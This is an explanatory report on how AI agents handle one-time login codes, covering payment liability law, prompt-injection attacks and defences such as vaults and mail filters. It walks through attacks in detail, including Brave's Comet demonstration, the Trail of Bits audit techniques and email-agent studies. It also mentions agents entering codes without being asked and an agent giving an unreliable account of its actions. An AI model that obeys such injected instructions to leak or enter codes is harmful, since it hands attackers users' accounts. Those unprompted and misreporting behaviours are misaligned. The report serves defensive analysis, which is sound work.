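Under PSD2, more depends on how carefully the customer behaved. Customers must take all reasonable steps to keep their payment credentials safe, and must follow the bank's terms of use if those terms are objective, non-discriminatory and proportionate. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment, but the customer bears the whole loss if they acted fraudulently, or broke these duties deliberately or through gross negligence. *Financial AI's New Rules*, a BriefGlance news article, says the provider must generally give a refund unless it can prove the human user's gross negligence, and notes that such rules were built around human actors.

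Gross negligence means a serious lack of care. The directive's example is keeping the credentials next to the payment instrument in a form that other people can easily find. This is close to writing the PIN on the card, which doesn't change what the consumer owes under Regulation E. An agent user might therefore lose protection in Germany that they would have in Ohio.

Connecting a mailbox to a well-known company's agent through the mail provider's own permission screen would be hard to call gross negligence, because many careful people do it and the screen doesn't mention bank codes. A user who pastes a bank password and the account's TOTP key into a prompt is closer to the directive's example, because anyone who reads the prompt has everything needed to log in.

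A deliberate breach may be a bigger risk for the user than negligence. Suppose a bank's terms clearly forbid sharing codes, and a customer who has read them clicks to let an agent use a code from the bank. Even if the customer chose a reputable agent and checked its settings, they deliberately did what the terms forbid. If an unauthorised payment follows, the bank could argue that the customer must bear the whole loss. The customer's best replies are that a ban on every kind of software help is disproportionate, and that something other than the sharing caused the loss. It is unsettled how courts will treat this.

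Under PSD2, a bank's record that someone used the payment instrument, such as a log entry reading "user verified", is not necessarily enough to prove that the customer authorised the payment or was grossly negligent.

In the US, a ban on sharing codes does less to shift the loss to the customer. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act voids any agreement that waives a consumer's rights under it, and the CFPB says that a contract can't restrict those rights. If a transfer was unauthorised under Regulation E, a term about codes doesn't make the consumer pay for it. According to Mondaq's text, banks may still use contract terms to limit or disallow the use of bank-issued credentials for payments by agents. A customer who ignores such a term may lose the service even if they keep the right to a refund.

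The user may also have a claim against the agent's maker, and Goodwin thinks the real risk lies in these disputes. Whether the agent exceeded its instructions depends on what they were, and an "always allow" prompt is poor evidence of that for either side. According to Mondaq, Visa now requires companies that offer payments through agents to register with it, verify the user's instruction, enforce limits that match what the user delegated, and keep records. The shop's log lacks these records. They exist only for payments made under the card network's rules, and an agent that logs in to a shop with an emailed code doesn't necessarily create them.

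### What regulators have said about payments by agents

Regulators in 2025 and 2026 mostly asked who should be liable for agents' payments, and few answered. In November 2025 the EBA issued a factsheet on how the EU's AI Act affects banking and payments. Regulation Tomorrow reports that the EBA saw no immediate need to issue new guidelines or review existing ones. But the factsheet was about whether the AI Act fits with banking law, so it doesn't settle whether an agent may complete strong customer authentication.

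That question came before European supervisors in February 2026, when the payments company Stripe presented at one of their forums. The summary in *EFIF SoCs meeting February 2026* (2026), from the EU's securities regulator ESMA, lists strong customer authentication, fraud and liability among the policy issues that Stripe said shopping by agents might raise. A month later, Osborne Clarke's *Agentic Payments* (2026) still described authorisation, authentication and liability as open questions in the EU.

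US officials have spoken about responsibility in general terms. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that businesses using AI agents cannot abdicate responsibility when something goes wrong, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026). This should help a consumer harmed by a company's agent, but it is less relevant to a consumer whose own agent has misused a code. In Congress, Representative Bill Foster asked in June whether there was enough legal certainty about what happens when an agent's payment goes wrong, according to the Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026).

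The UK has come closest to changing its rules. In March 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority confirmed that existing consumer law applies to AI agents, according to The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*. On 25 March the FCA said it would consider whether payments regulation needs to change to support agents. Payment Expert (2026), a trade publication, called this a notable step for a regulator that had preferred to apply existing rules to new technology. In a July consultation, HM Treasury acknowledged that the UK's payment regulations predate AI agents and "may not fully facilitate" their use. It asked whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorised payments need updating. The consultation closed on 6 October, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Modernising Payment Services Regulation HM Treasury Consultation* (2026).

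The law firm Pinsent Masons expects new UK rules on consent for agents' transactions, because the rules on strong customer authentication were designed for payments that people start themselves, and they don't suit an agent that makes many payments.

One possible model for liability is the UK scheme that reimburses customers whom fraudsters trick into sending money. The sending and receiving payment providers each pay half of the reimbursement, which is capped at £85,000. Freshfields (2026) warns that a similar rule for agents could expose providers to large losses because agents can authorise payments so quickly. The two providers would share the cost of an agent's mistake even if neither had built the agent, and Freshfields suggests that they consider risk-sharing contracts with the agents' developers.

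## When an outsider's instructions reach the agent

Prompt injection lets someone other than the user direct the agent. The clearest case involving a one-time code is a demonstration from August 2025. In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib, two employees of the browser company Brave, showed how a Reddit comment could make the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser give away a login code from the user's email. Brave was building a rival assistant, so it had a commercial interest in the finding, but Perplexity acknowledged the flaw within two days.

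### A Reddit comment and a login code

The user in the demonstration opens a Reddit post and clicks Comet's button for summarising the page. One of the comments contains instructions behind a spoiler tag, which hides text until a reader clicks on it. Comet gives its language model part of the page without separating the user's words from the page's, and the assistant follows the instructions:

1. It opens the user's Perplexity account page and copies the email address.
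2. It goes to Perplexity's login page and requests a code for that address.
3. It opens Gmail, where the user is already logged in, and reads the code.
4. It posts the address and the code as a reply to the Reddit comment.

The attacker reads the reply and can use it to log in to the victim's Perplexity account, with no action from the victim after the first click.

The second step has to get around the user's existing Perplexity login, because the site would have no reason to ask a logged-in user for a code. The comment sends the assistant to Perplexity's web address with an extra dot at the end. The browser treats this as a different domain, so the existing login doesn't carry over.

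Browsers have long had rules that stop one website from reading another, and Chaikin and Sahib call them "effectively useless" here. The rules stop a program on the Reddit page from reading Gmail, but they don't apply to the assistant because it opens Gmail as the user would, with the user's login.

### The fixes and Perplexity's response

Brave reported the flaw on 25 July 2025. Perplexity made a first fix on 27 July, but Brave tested it the next day and found it incomplete. On 11 August Brave gave a week's notice that it would publish. Its test on 13 August suggested that Perplexity had fixed the flaw, and it published on 20 August. After publishing, Brave tested again, found that Perplexity still hadn't fully stopped this kind of attack, and reported it again.

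Perplexity's head of communications said "This vulnerability is fixed" and that the company had worked with Brave to repair it, according to PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection*. This may be compatible with Brave's update, which was about this kind of attack in general, because a fix can stop the published attack and still miss variations on it. Two months later, PPC Land reports, Brave found that it could also get instructions into Comet through screenshots.

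In *Agentic Browser Security*, a comment on Brave's post, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) doubted that anyone could fix the problem completely. Brave had recommended that browsers separate the user's instructions from the page's content. Willison replied that a language model receives both as one stream of text, and that after nearly three years of attempts nobody had shown a convincing way to tell them apart. He thought the objection applied to Brave's own assistant too. The screenshot attack, which Willison also covered, supports him to some extent, because the model read text too faint for a person to see in an image.

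Perplexity had also received an early warning in April 2025, when Trail of Bits, a security firm it had hired, tested Comet before launch. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet*, published in February 2026, describes five working attacks. In each, a user asked for a summary of a page the attacker controlled, and the user's Gmail messages were sent to the attacker's server.

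The testers combined four techniques: fake instructions for summarising the page, fake security checks, fake system messages and fake requests from the user. In one attack they accidentally misspelled several words in a fake system warning, and the assistant obeyed it. When they corrected the spelling, the assistant recognised the warning as a fraud. It could sometimes spot a trick, but a defence that depends on the attacker's spelling is unreliable.

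The Trail of Bits audit shows that these attacks were possible, but it gives no success rates, so it doesn't show how reliable they were. Perplexity's security lead said the audit helped the company close the gaps before launch. But in July Brave again got into Gmail through a request for a summary, so either some gaps remained open or Brave found a new one of the same type.

Perplexity has since added more protection. CIOL's *Perplexity Introduces BrowseSafe to Secure AI Browsing from Hidden Threats* describes three layers: software that scans web content for injected instructions, limits on the assistant's tools, and a prompt for the user to confirm sensitive actions. The last two still help if the scanner misses something.

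### One factor, leaked

To log in to Perplexity in the demonstration, a person needs an email address and the code sent to it. An email address isn't a secret, so the code is the main proof of identity. The demonstration therefore shows an agent leaking the code for a single-factor login, not two factors failing together.

If Perplexity had also asked for a password, the Reddit reply would have let an attacker log in only if they already had the password, for example from buying a batch of stolen ones. Chaikin and Sahib mention saved passwords among the things an injected command might extract, but their demonstration doesn't extract one.

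In the earlier shop example, an outsider controls an agent with access to both the logged-in account and the mailbox, so the two factors would fail together.

### Entering a code and leaking one

An agent under an outsider's instructions can enter the code itself or pass it on. These two attacks need different things from the attacker.

| | The agent enters the code | The agent leaks the code |
|---|---|---|
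| What the agent must do | Complete the whole action on the site | Read the code and send it out |
| Does the attacker need the password? | No, if the user is already logged in | Yes, if the login asks for one |
| Does the attacker need a way to receive data? | No | Yes |
| Who has to be quick? | The agent, which takes seconds | The attacker, who must use the code before it expires |
| Which device does the service see? | The one the user's agent normally uses | The attacker's |
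| What does the attacker get? | The result of that one action | A logged-in session of his own |

Suppose the attacker wants the user's next parcel. He places instructions in a product review, and the agent reads them while shopping, changes the delivery address and enters the code the shop sends. The attacker never sees the account or the code and doesn't need to be online at the time, but he can't explore the account or correct the agent if it gets stuck on a page.

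Leaking a code takes less work from the agent, which only has to find a message and send six digits somewhere, but more from the attacker. The attacker, or a program, has to be watching for the code, and the login then comes from a device that is new to the service. Many services require a further check in that case. An attacker who gets through can do whatever the account allows until the session ends.

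The first attack can also give the attacker lasting control of the shop account. If the agent changes the account's email address to the attacker's, all later codes and password resets go to him.

The Comet demonstration is evidence only that agents can leak codes. The best evidence that they will enter codes improperly is the study by Breckenridge and colleagues, in which most models sometimes did so without being asked. This suggests that an outsider who asked an agent to enter a code wouldn't meet much resistance.

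### Which change would have broken the chain

One defense is to deny the agent access to the user's mailbox. If Comet's assistant had been unable to open Gmail, it couldn't have read the code, whatever the comment told it to do. The user had asked only for a summary of a Reddit page, and Chaikin and Sahib ask whether a browser needs to open email accounts for such a task. This restriction would also stop the agent from entering emailed codes and from helping users with their mail. A narrower version would block only the messages that contain codes.

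If the assistant had been barred from posting on Reddit, it would have had the code but no way to deliver it as the comment instructed. But an assistant can send data out without posting. In one of the Trail of Bits attacks, the assistant sent out the Gmail messages by visiting a web address that included their text. A six-digit code fits easily into a web address, so the rule would have to cover every page the assistant opens as well as everything it posts. Even then, it wouldn't stop an agent from entering the code itself.

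Making a code work only in the browser that requested it would have stopped the attack as Brave built it, because the assistant requested the code in the victim's browser and the attacker would have entered it in his own. But anyone who knows the email address can request a code, so the attacker could have requested one from his own browser and had the assistant read him that code, which would then have worked. The restriction makes the timing harder for the attacker but doesn't stop this version of the attack. It also doesn't help when the agent enters the code itself, because the agent then requests and enters it in the same browser.

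Asking the user to confirm before the assistant posted on Reddit would probably have stopped the attack, since a user who asked for a summary would wonder why the assistant wanted to post a reply. Chaikin and Sahib recommend confirmation for sensitive actions regardless of what the agent has planned. Confirmation is less reliable when the injected action resembles the task, because the user may not notice what the code is for, and it fails if the user chose "always allow" earlier.

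If the agent writes the text of the question, an attacker who controls the agent can have it describe the action as something harmless. The browser or the connector should therefore show the actual recipient and content.

Of the four measures, only removing mailbox access stops both kinds of attack and their easy variations, as long as the code comes by email. If a task needs the mailbox, confirmation is the best of the other three.

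### Tests on agents with real mailboxes

The Comet cases are single attacks that worked. *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2025) measures how often such attacks work on agents that handle email, and its latest version uses models from 2025 and 2026. The attacker knows only the victim's email address and sends a message to it. The message imitates a technical notice from a mail system, so that the harmful action looks like a repair the agent must make before it can finish the user's task, whereas most earlier attacks simply order the agent to do something.

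The controlled part of the study tested five emails for each combination of four agent frameworks, six models and four goals, for a total of 480 trials. The attack succeeded in 353 of them, or 73.5%. In 92 of the 120 trials where the goal was to find a private message and send it to the attacker, the agent did so. Under the same conditions, four simple attacks of the older type succeeded in 4.6% to 8.1% of trials, and the best of the other methods tested reached 33.1%.

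The number of successful attacks varied somewhat by model, from 46 in 80 trials against Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 68 in 80 against DeepSeek-V3.2.

The researchers then tested 63 email applications by planting messages in their own mailboxes. The attack eventually succeeded in all 870 combinations of application, model and mail service. With Gmail, it took 696 attempts to succeed in 378 combinations, so just over half of the attempts worked.

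Wu and colleagues had the agents steal billing messages, not codes. An agent would steal a code in the same way, by searching the mailbox, copying the text and sending it to an address. But codes expire, unlike bills, and a model may be more careful with something labelled as a security code. The study is good evidence that these agents leak mail, but indirect evidence that they would leak codes.

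The results also may not carry over to products such as Dot or Grok Bot, because the researchers found the applications on GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share software. The perfect score covers all 63 applications, but six of them require the user to confirm sensitive actions, so it doesn't mean that all 63 would send out private mail without the user's confirmation.

When Wu and colleagues told the model to distrust claims about the state of the mailbox, the attack's success rate fell only to 60.6%. Limiting the agent's tools according to the task brought it down to 26.7%. Their own guard checks with the mail provider whether the claimed fault exists, then checks whether the proposed action fits the user's task. It stopped all 480 attacks, but they designed it for this attack, and an attacker who knew about it would try a different false claim.

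Four popular spam classifiers flagged only 5% to 9% of the attack emails. The researchers notified 67 vendors, and 22 acknowledged the risk, but the flaws were still unfixed at publication.

### A benchmark with a security code in it

The well-known test *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates workplaces in which an agent performs tasks for a user while reading data that an attacker has tampered with. In one of the six attacks on the simulated mailbox, the attacker tries to make the agent find a Facebook security code in the user's email and send it to the attacker. A fixed rule, rather than a language model, checks whether the agent did so.

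The original release by Debenedetti and colleagues paired 97 user tasks with 27 attacks, giving 629 cases. GPT-4o, then the main model in the study, carried out the attacker's goal in 47.7% of cases, and Claude 3 Opus did so in 11.3%. These scores are now out of date, but another finding may have held up better. Attacks rarely succeeded when the goal was unusually sensitive, such as emailing an authentication code. Even in 2024, models seem to have treated a code as something they shouldn't send to strangers.

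That is some reason to expect codes to be safer than bills, but the attacks were simple, and each openly stated what the attacker wanted. According to The Decoder, Perplexity similarly criticizes such benchmarks because attackers on real websites can hide instructions in much messier content. The weak results for simple attacks in the study of email agents support this criticism, since an agent can ignore a blunt request and still do the same thing when the attacker gives it a plausible reason.

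*AgentDojo* tested a defence in which the agent chose its tools before reading any untrusted data and could use no others. An agent asked to summarise some emails, for example, had no tool for sending mail when it reached the attacker's request. This cut attackers' success rate against GPT-4o to 7.5%. The same defence in Comet would have kept the assistant from using Gmail or posting while it summarised a page.

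The method is less useful when the task itself needs a code. An agent logging in to a shop needs tools for both the shop and the mailbox, and an outsider needs no other tools to get it to enter a code. Debenedetti and colleagues found that in 17% of their cases, the tools needed for the user's task were also sufficient for the attack.

Researchers still use an expanded version of the benchmark. The UK Government's *AgentDojo* page lists 14 attacks on the mailbox suite, up from six, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts more than 900 combinations of task and attack. The mailbox scores need careful interpretation, however, because an agent that completes neither the user's task nor the attacker's counts as having resisted the attack. *AutoDojo* (2026) leaves the mailbox suite out because this happened in 52.9% of its cases. Another flaw, identified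 in *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), is that some injected text overwrites information the agent needs, such as the details of a bill it has to pay, so the agent fails the user's task even if it resists the attack.

### Whether newer models resist

There is good evidence that newer models resist injection much better, so one could argue that most of this is out of date. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attempt had to make the agent take the harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, also hide it from the user in its final answer. Attempts succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the weakest model.

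The attackers could see the user's conversation with the agent before they wrote their text, and they knew the exact action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, well above what would happen in ordinary use.

*ClawSafety* (2026) describes similar caution in an agent with a mailbox. The agent rejected every message from an unknown address, however the attacker framed it. When a message from the most trusted sender asked it to change some settings, the agent compared the new values with five local files, found a mismatch and flagged a probable fraud. It accepted a false value only in a later version of the attack, when all five files agreed with that value.

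These defences don't fully cover one-time codes. In the Comet demonstration, the instructions came from a web page, so a rule about unknown senders wouldn't have applied. The message containing the code was real and came from Perplexity itself, so there was no false value for the agent to find, and the only problem was where the code went.

The competition's success rates of 0.5% to 8.5% are also hard to reconcile with the 73.5% in the study of email agents, though both tested fairly recent models. They differ partly because the competition averaged over every attempt, including clumsy ones, and usually required attackers to hide their work, while Wu and colleagues used one carefully developed method and didn't require concealment. An attacker can likewise test many texts on his own copy of an agent and send victims the one that works, so the competition's average may understate his chance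 of success.

### What a low success rate means

Even if 0.5% is the right figure, an attacker doesn't have to stop after one message. If each attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is:

```
P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^n
```

With the lowest and highest rates from the competition, this gives:

| Success rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 500 attempts |
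|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% | 92% |
| 8.5% | 8.5% | 59% | more than 99.9% | more than 99.9% |

The table probably overstates the danger when all the attempts target one user. An agent that ignores a message will usually ignore a near copy of it, so the attempts aren't independent. The mail provider may block the sender, and a user who sees a hundred strange emails may disconnect the agent. An attempt also counts only if the agent reads the message.

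These objections are weaker if the attacker writes to many people. At a 0.5% success rate, sending one message to each of 100,000 users of the same agent would produce about 500 successes, provided the agent reads them all, and each user would see at most one odd email. Dziemian and colleagues also found that successes against each model in the competition grew roughly in line with attempts, with no sign of levelling off.

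Limits on wrong guesses don't protect against injected instructions, because the service receives a code only if the agent obeys them, and that code is correct. An injection that works once in 200 attempts is 5,000 times as likely to succeed as a single guess at a six-digit code, and the 199 failed attempts don't count towards the limit.

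## Keeping codes out of the agent's reach

A hijacked agent can't misuse a code it can't get. Products that promise to keep codes from agents may work in either of two ways. Some hide the digits from the language model, so it can't repeat them to anyone. Others stop the agent from passing the check unless a person takes part. If a product only hides the digits, other software enters the code for the agent, so an outsider who controls the agent can still have it do things that require a code, such as changing a delivery address.

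### Vaults that fill in codes unseen

The password manager 1Password can sign Anthropic's agent Claude in to websites without showing it the password or the TOTP code. 1Password describes the process roughly as follows:

1. The user pairs the Claude desktop app with the 1Password app once. 1Password checks the Claude app's digital signature and rejects requests from other programs.
2. When Claude needs to sign in somewhere, it names the site and can add a short reason.
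3. 1Password shows the user a prompt with the matching logins. The user can approve, choose a different login or refuse.
4. The 1Password browser extension receives the approved login and fills it in, but only on a page that matches the websites saved with it.
5. Claude stops reading the page while the extension fills in and submits the form. If the submission fails, the extension clears the fields before Claude looks again.

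Claude sees the login's title, username and websites, and it learns whether the sign-in worked.

Hiding a single TOTP code does little good because it expires within a minute or so, but the key produces every later code, so hiding the key is far more useful. The check on the web address also helps, because an agent that follows a link to a fake login page can't get the extension to fill anything in there.

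The prompt stops Claude from signing in alone. Each new session needs a new prompt, but within a session the extension keeps the approved login in memory until Claude finishes the task, the browser closes or nine hours have passed. If a user approves a shop login in the morning and the shop requires another TOTP code in the afternoon, the extension may be able to fill it without another prompt.

The user also approves only the login, so letting Claude log in to check an order doesn't mean approving a new delivery address. The prompt shows which site Claude is trying to log in to, and 1Password treats Claude's stated reason as an unverified claim. 1Password acknowledges that what Claude does once logged in depends on Anthropic's safeguards.

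H Company, which offers browser agents to developers, also uses 1Password vaults but describes no step in which a person approves the agent's use of a login or code. The developer gives H Company a service account token for the vault and links the vault to a browser in H Company's cloud. When the agent reaches a page that matches a stored login, H Company offers it an action called "fill_secret_at". The agent can use the same action for a TOTP code, which the software types into the page without showing it to the model.

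An outsider who hijacks that agent can't steal the code, but he may still be able to misuse an account through the agent. If he wants the agent to change something on a site whose login is in the vault, the agent opens the real site, the address matches and the software enters the code.

H Company has a separate tool for codes sent by email or text. When the agent requests a code, a program on the developer's side finds it and returns only the code or login link. The mailbox version searches unread mail from newest to oldest, extracts the code and marks the message as read so that a retry can't pick up an old code. The model sees the code but none of the user's other mail. If the developer hasn't set up a mailbox or another source, the tool prompts a person to type the code.

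| Arrangement | Does the model see the code? | Can the agent pass the check without a person? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reads the mailbox through a connector | Yes | Yes, unless its maker requires approval |
| H Company's tool, reading a mailbox | Yes, but no other mail | Yes |
| H Company's tool, asking a person | Yes | No |
| H Company's vault | No | Yes |
| 1Password for Claude | No | Not until the user approves the login for that session |
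| User types the code into the page while the agent isn't looking | No | No |

Browser Use can connect to 1Password in two ways. A developer can link a whole vault to a task, or a user can connect a personal account and approve each login. So a user can't tell which arrangement they have just from knowing that the vault is 1Password's. Even with a personal account, if filling in the login fails and the agent retries the same login, it can reuse the approval.

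Asking a person each time adds delay and may also make the check less reliable. At the launch of Meta's agent, Muse, company executives said that people who must approve every small action may start to approve by reflex, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Muse therefore asks before more sensitive actions but goes ahead with lower-risk ones the user has already authorised. This suggests asking before releasing codes for password changes and payments, but perhaps not for every newspaper login. The vault would need information about what each code is for, though, and a TOTP code doesn't contain it.

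### Filtering mail before the agent reads it

A vault can hide only the codes it computes. If a service emails its codes, something else has to remove them before the agent reads the mail.

According to reports from Muse's launch in September 2026, Meta's mail connector filtered out one-time codes and login links. Sheasha (2026), in *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, explains that Meta assumed, in designing the wider system, that an attacker might reach the agent through the data it reads. Meta therefore runs Muse in an isolated part of a cloud computer, withholds real credentials from it and routes its dealings with the outside world through Sentinel, a component Muse can't override. Withholding the mailbox password doesn't by itself stop Muse from reading a code in the mailbox, but a mail filter would fit this design.

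Muse may no longer filter mail this way. Sheasha describes the system at launch and adds that Meta will make changes as threats evolve. A user can test the filter by having a service send a code and then asking Muse to use it. If Muse enters the code, the filter has failed for that service. If Muse replies that it can't find the message, that is weaker evidence about the filter, because Muse's explanation was unreliable in the dispute over the Messages database.

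Users can also put a filter between the agent and the mailbox. One such program, AgentCloak, holds the mailbox credentials itself and lets the agent search, read and draft mail but not send or delete it. It blocks password resets, login codes and login alerts before the agent sees them, and users can switch this category off separately from the one for financial mail. However, the filter must read all the mail to sort it, so users of the hosted version have to trust one more company with their mailbox.

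A filter that keeps codes from an agent has to recognise more than six-digit numbers. Leave Me Alone's *Prioritising verification codes* describes a mail tool that does the opposite, making sure login messages reach the inbox. The tool detects one-time passcodes, login links, email confirmation links and security codes. A filter for an agent would need to catch all of these, as well as password resets.

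If the filter removes only codes, an agent may be able to get around it using emailed links. A login link lets in whoever clicks it, and a reset link lets them choose a new password. The hypothetical user from the access graph has a vault that accepts an emailed recovery link. If the connector hides codes but shows the agent that link, the agent can open the vault and get the mailbox password. It can then log in to webmail, where the connector's filter doesn't apply, and read the codes.

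#### Ways around a mail filter

Even a filter that recognises every message containing a code works only on the route where it is installed. Muse's cloud computer includes a browser, so a user who logs in to webmail there may give Muse the unfiltered inbox. Sheasha also writes that Muse can build its own connectors to services that have a programming interface. Many mail providers have one, and a connector that Muse built would deliver the codes unless Meta also filters the mail at a later point.

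Even with a mail filter, an agent that works from screenshots can read a code in the mail app's window or in a notification. The filter also doesn't cover texts, such as those in the Messages database that Muse was syncing on Aten's Mac.

A filter that relies on the sender can miss forwarded codes. If a shop sends codes to an old address, and the user forwards everything from there to the mailbox the agent reads, the messages may appear to come from the user, depending on how the forwarding works. A family member might also forward a code with "is this yours?" at the top.

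A filter that relies on a message's text can miss some codes. Most services write something like "your code is 482913", but a service might send a short phrase, mix letters with digits, put the code in an image or write in a language that the filter's maker never tested. A stricter filter could hide every message with a four-digit number or a link, but it would also hide receipts, delivery notices and invitations, which the user presumably connected the agent to handle.

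### What a 1% miss rate means

Suppose a filter misses 1% of code messages and a user receives 50 of them over a few months. If each miss is independent of the others, the chance that at least one code gets through is:

```
P(at least one) = 1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 0.395, or about 39%
```

So a filter that sounds nearly perfect would let a code through for roughly two users in five.

But the filter's misses are correlated. A service uses the same template for every code email and changes only the digits, so a filter will probably catch all of that service's code emails or miss them all.

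To see how much this matters, take the extreme case. The filter always catches the messages from 99 services in every 100 and always misses those from the other one. The user's 50 messages come from five services, ten from each. At least one message gets through only if the user has an account with a service that the filter misses:

```
P(at least one) = 1 − 0.99^5 ≈ 0.049, or about 5%
```

| | Independent misses | Misses that follow the template |
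|---|---|---|
| Average number of codes that get through | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that at least one gets through | 39% | 5% |
| Average number that get through, if any do | 1.3 | 10.2 |

The filter misses 1% of messages in both columns. When the misses follow the template, most users are better off, but about one user in 20 has an account for which every code reaches the agent. Real filters probably fall between the two columns, and closer to the right-hand one if they judge messages by sender or fixed phrases.

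An attacker would prefer misses that depend on the email template (the right-hand column) to random ones. If misses were random, he would have to trigger about 70 codes to have an even chance of getting one past the filter, and the user would probably notice 70 unexpected emails. If misses depend on the template, he can open his own accounts with various services, connect a copy of the same agent and see which services' codes it can read. He then targets people who use those services, and his first attempt gets past the filter.

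The average also treats all codes as equally valuable. Suppose a user gets 100 code messages a year, including 60 from a streaming service, 39 from a shop and one from a bank. One filter misses three of the streaming codes and catches the other 97% of the messages. Another misses only the bank code and catches 99%. The second filter has the better average, but the first is better for this user because it catches the bank code.

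A filter's maker could tell users more by listing the senders it has tested than by publishing the percentage of codes the filter catches. It would have to keep testing, because a filter that catches all of a service's codes can miss all of them after the service redesigns its email. A cautious user could also block the agent from seeing any mail from a particular sender, such as a bank. The wording of the bank's codes then wouldn't matter, but the agent couldn't help with emailed statements either.

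### Addresses that receive only chosen mail

If a filter on the whole inbox fails to recognise a message containing a code, the agent can read it. The user can avoid this by giving the agent a separate address and forwarding only chosen messages there. Any message the forwarding rule doesn't recognise then stays in the user's own inbox. The agent gets stuck if it needed that message, which is annoying but doesn't expose anything.

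Muse users can set up a dedicated email address for Muse, which lets them share specific messages with it without giving it access to their entire inbox (Bell, *How to set up a dedicated email address for your Muse*, 30 November 2026).

How much this protects codes depends on the forwarding. Nylas describes three ways to send Gmail messages to an agent's address:

- Gmail can forward all new mail except spam. The agent then sees every new code, much as it would with a connector, though not the older mail.
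- Gmail can forward messages that match a search by sender, subject or label.
- The user can forward individual messages by hand.

A user who forwards a code by hand can first see in the message which service sent it and perhaps what it is for. This gives the user much the same control as an approval prompt, with the advantage that the service wrote the text, not the agent. But forwarding by hand is slow, and it fails if the user is in a meeting when the code arrives.

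A rule works without the user but has to be written carefully. If it matches words in the subject line, such as "login code", as well as the sender, it usually keeps password resets out. If the service later changes its subject line, the rule stops matching and the agent has to ask for help.

#### One address for each login

AWS Security Agent, a tool from Amazon's cloud computing business, takes this further. It tries to break into a customer's own web applications (penetration testing) and has to log in to test the pages behind the login. Until August 2026, it couldn't log in if the application emailed a code. It now creates a unique forwarding address for each credential, according to AWS (2026). The customer adds a rule that forwards the application's login emails to that address, and the agent reads the code or link and submits it. AWS doesn't store the password to anyone's mailbox.

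This arrangement still lets the agent pass checks, but limits how many. Suppose an agent needs to log in to three of the 40 accounts that send codes to the same mailbox. With a connector it could read the codes for all 40, while with three forwarding addresses it gets only the codes for those three. The customer can end the agent's access to one account's codes by deleting one rule, without affecting the other two. Anchor Browser, another browser service for agents, similarly assigns a mailbox to each identity an agent uses and relies on a forwarding rule to send mail there.

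An address used only for one application's codes is also harder for an outsider to write to, because the user has no reason to give it to anyone else. The attackers in the study of email agents needed only the victim's address, and people give their main address to every shop they use.

AWS customers can choose what the agent logs in to, and AWS's *Provide authentication credentials for penetration testing* tells them to use test accounts instead of personal or administrative ones. Someone who hijacks the agent then gets into only a test account. A person who wants an agent to reorder their usual groceries doesn't have this option, because the agent needs their real account. Some services let the owner add a second user with fewer rights, which gives similar protection.

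### What Android hides from apps

The phone's operating system can also limit which apps read codes. Android has done so in two steps, both aimed at malicious apps.

In May 2024, Google (2024) announced that Android 15 would hide one-time passwords in notifications from most apps. In earlier versions, an app with notification access could read any code that appeared in a notification. According to Android Authority, Android 15 marks these notifications as sensitive and lets only trusted apps read them. Other apps receive only the words "sensitive notification content hidden". An agent's app that reads notifications so it can mention appointments would get this text instead of the code.

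Android has to work out which notifications contain codes. In *Sensitive notification content hidden from AutoResponder since Android 15 (fixable)*, Kosmala (2025) tells users of an app that answers messages automatically that this detection isn't completely reliable and that they can lift the restriction. The maker of an agent could publish similar instructions, and users who wanted the agent to work smoothly might follow them without thinking about codes.

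Android 17 makes most apps wait three hours before they can read texts that contain codes, according to Google's *Behavior changes*. During that time, Android doesn't tell the app that the text has arrived, and it leaves the text out when the app searches the message database. The delay, which is far longer than most codes last, applies even if the user has given the app permission to read texts.

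Which apps Google's delay covers depends on how the service formats its text. If the text names the website the code is for in a format that software can read, the delay applies to all apps except those associated with that website. For ordinary texts, the delay applies only to apps that target Android 17 or higher, meaning that the developer has declared the app ready for that version. An agent's app that still targets Android 16 could read an ordinary text immediately.

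Google also exempts the "default SMS assistant app" and companion apps for connected devices. These exemptions matter more for agents than for malware, because a user is unlikely to make a malicious program the default app for texts but might well choose a helpful agent if its maker offered that option.

Companion apps can copy codes from a phone to other devices. Phone Link shows a phone's notifications on a Windows PC, but Android 15 stopped it from showing some of them. Android Authority's *Android 15 is preventing Windows Phone Link from showing certain notifications* (2024) reported that Windows was warning users about this, and that only certain Samsung phones seemed to be exempt. For other phones at that time, the change probably also kept any codes in those notifications from an agent on the PC. If a phone does pass its texts to a computer, Android's delay doesn't affect what an agent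 reads there.

None of this affects a mail connector, which gets messages from the provider's server. An agent that can see the phone's screen may also read a code while the messages app is open. App developers can set the FLAG_SECURE flag to prevent the system from capturing what a window shows, which would suit an authenticator app.

### Moving the codes or moving the agent

A user can find out in about an hour which codes an agent can reach. An administrator can do the same for a company's accounts.

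1. **List the accounts that send codes, login links or reset links, and note where each one sends them.** Searching the mailbox and text messages for "code", "verify" and "reset your password" finds most of them. The vault will show which entries contain TOTP keys. Recovery needs its own column, because an account may text its login codes and email its password resets.

2. **List what the agent can read.** This includes connectors, webmail logins in any browser it uses, texts copied to a computer, notifications, vaults and forwarding rules. The mail provider's own security page is a better source than the agent, and so are the computer's permission settings.

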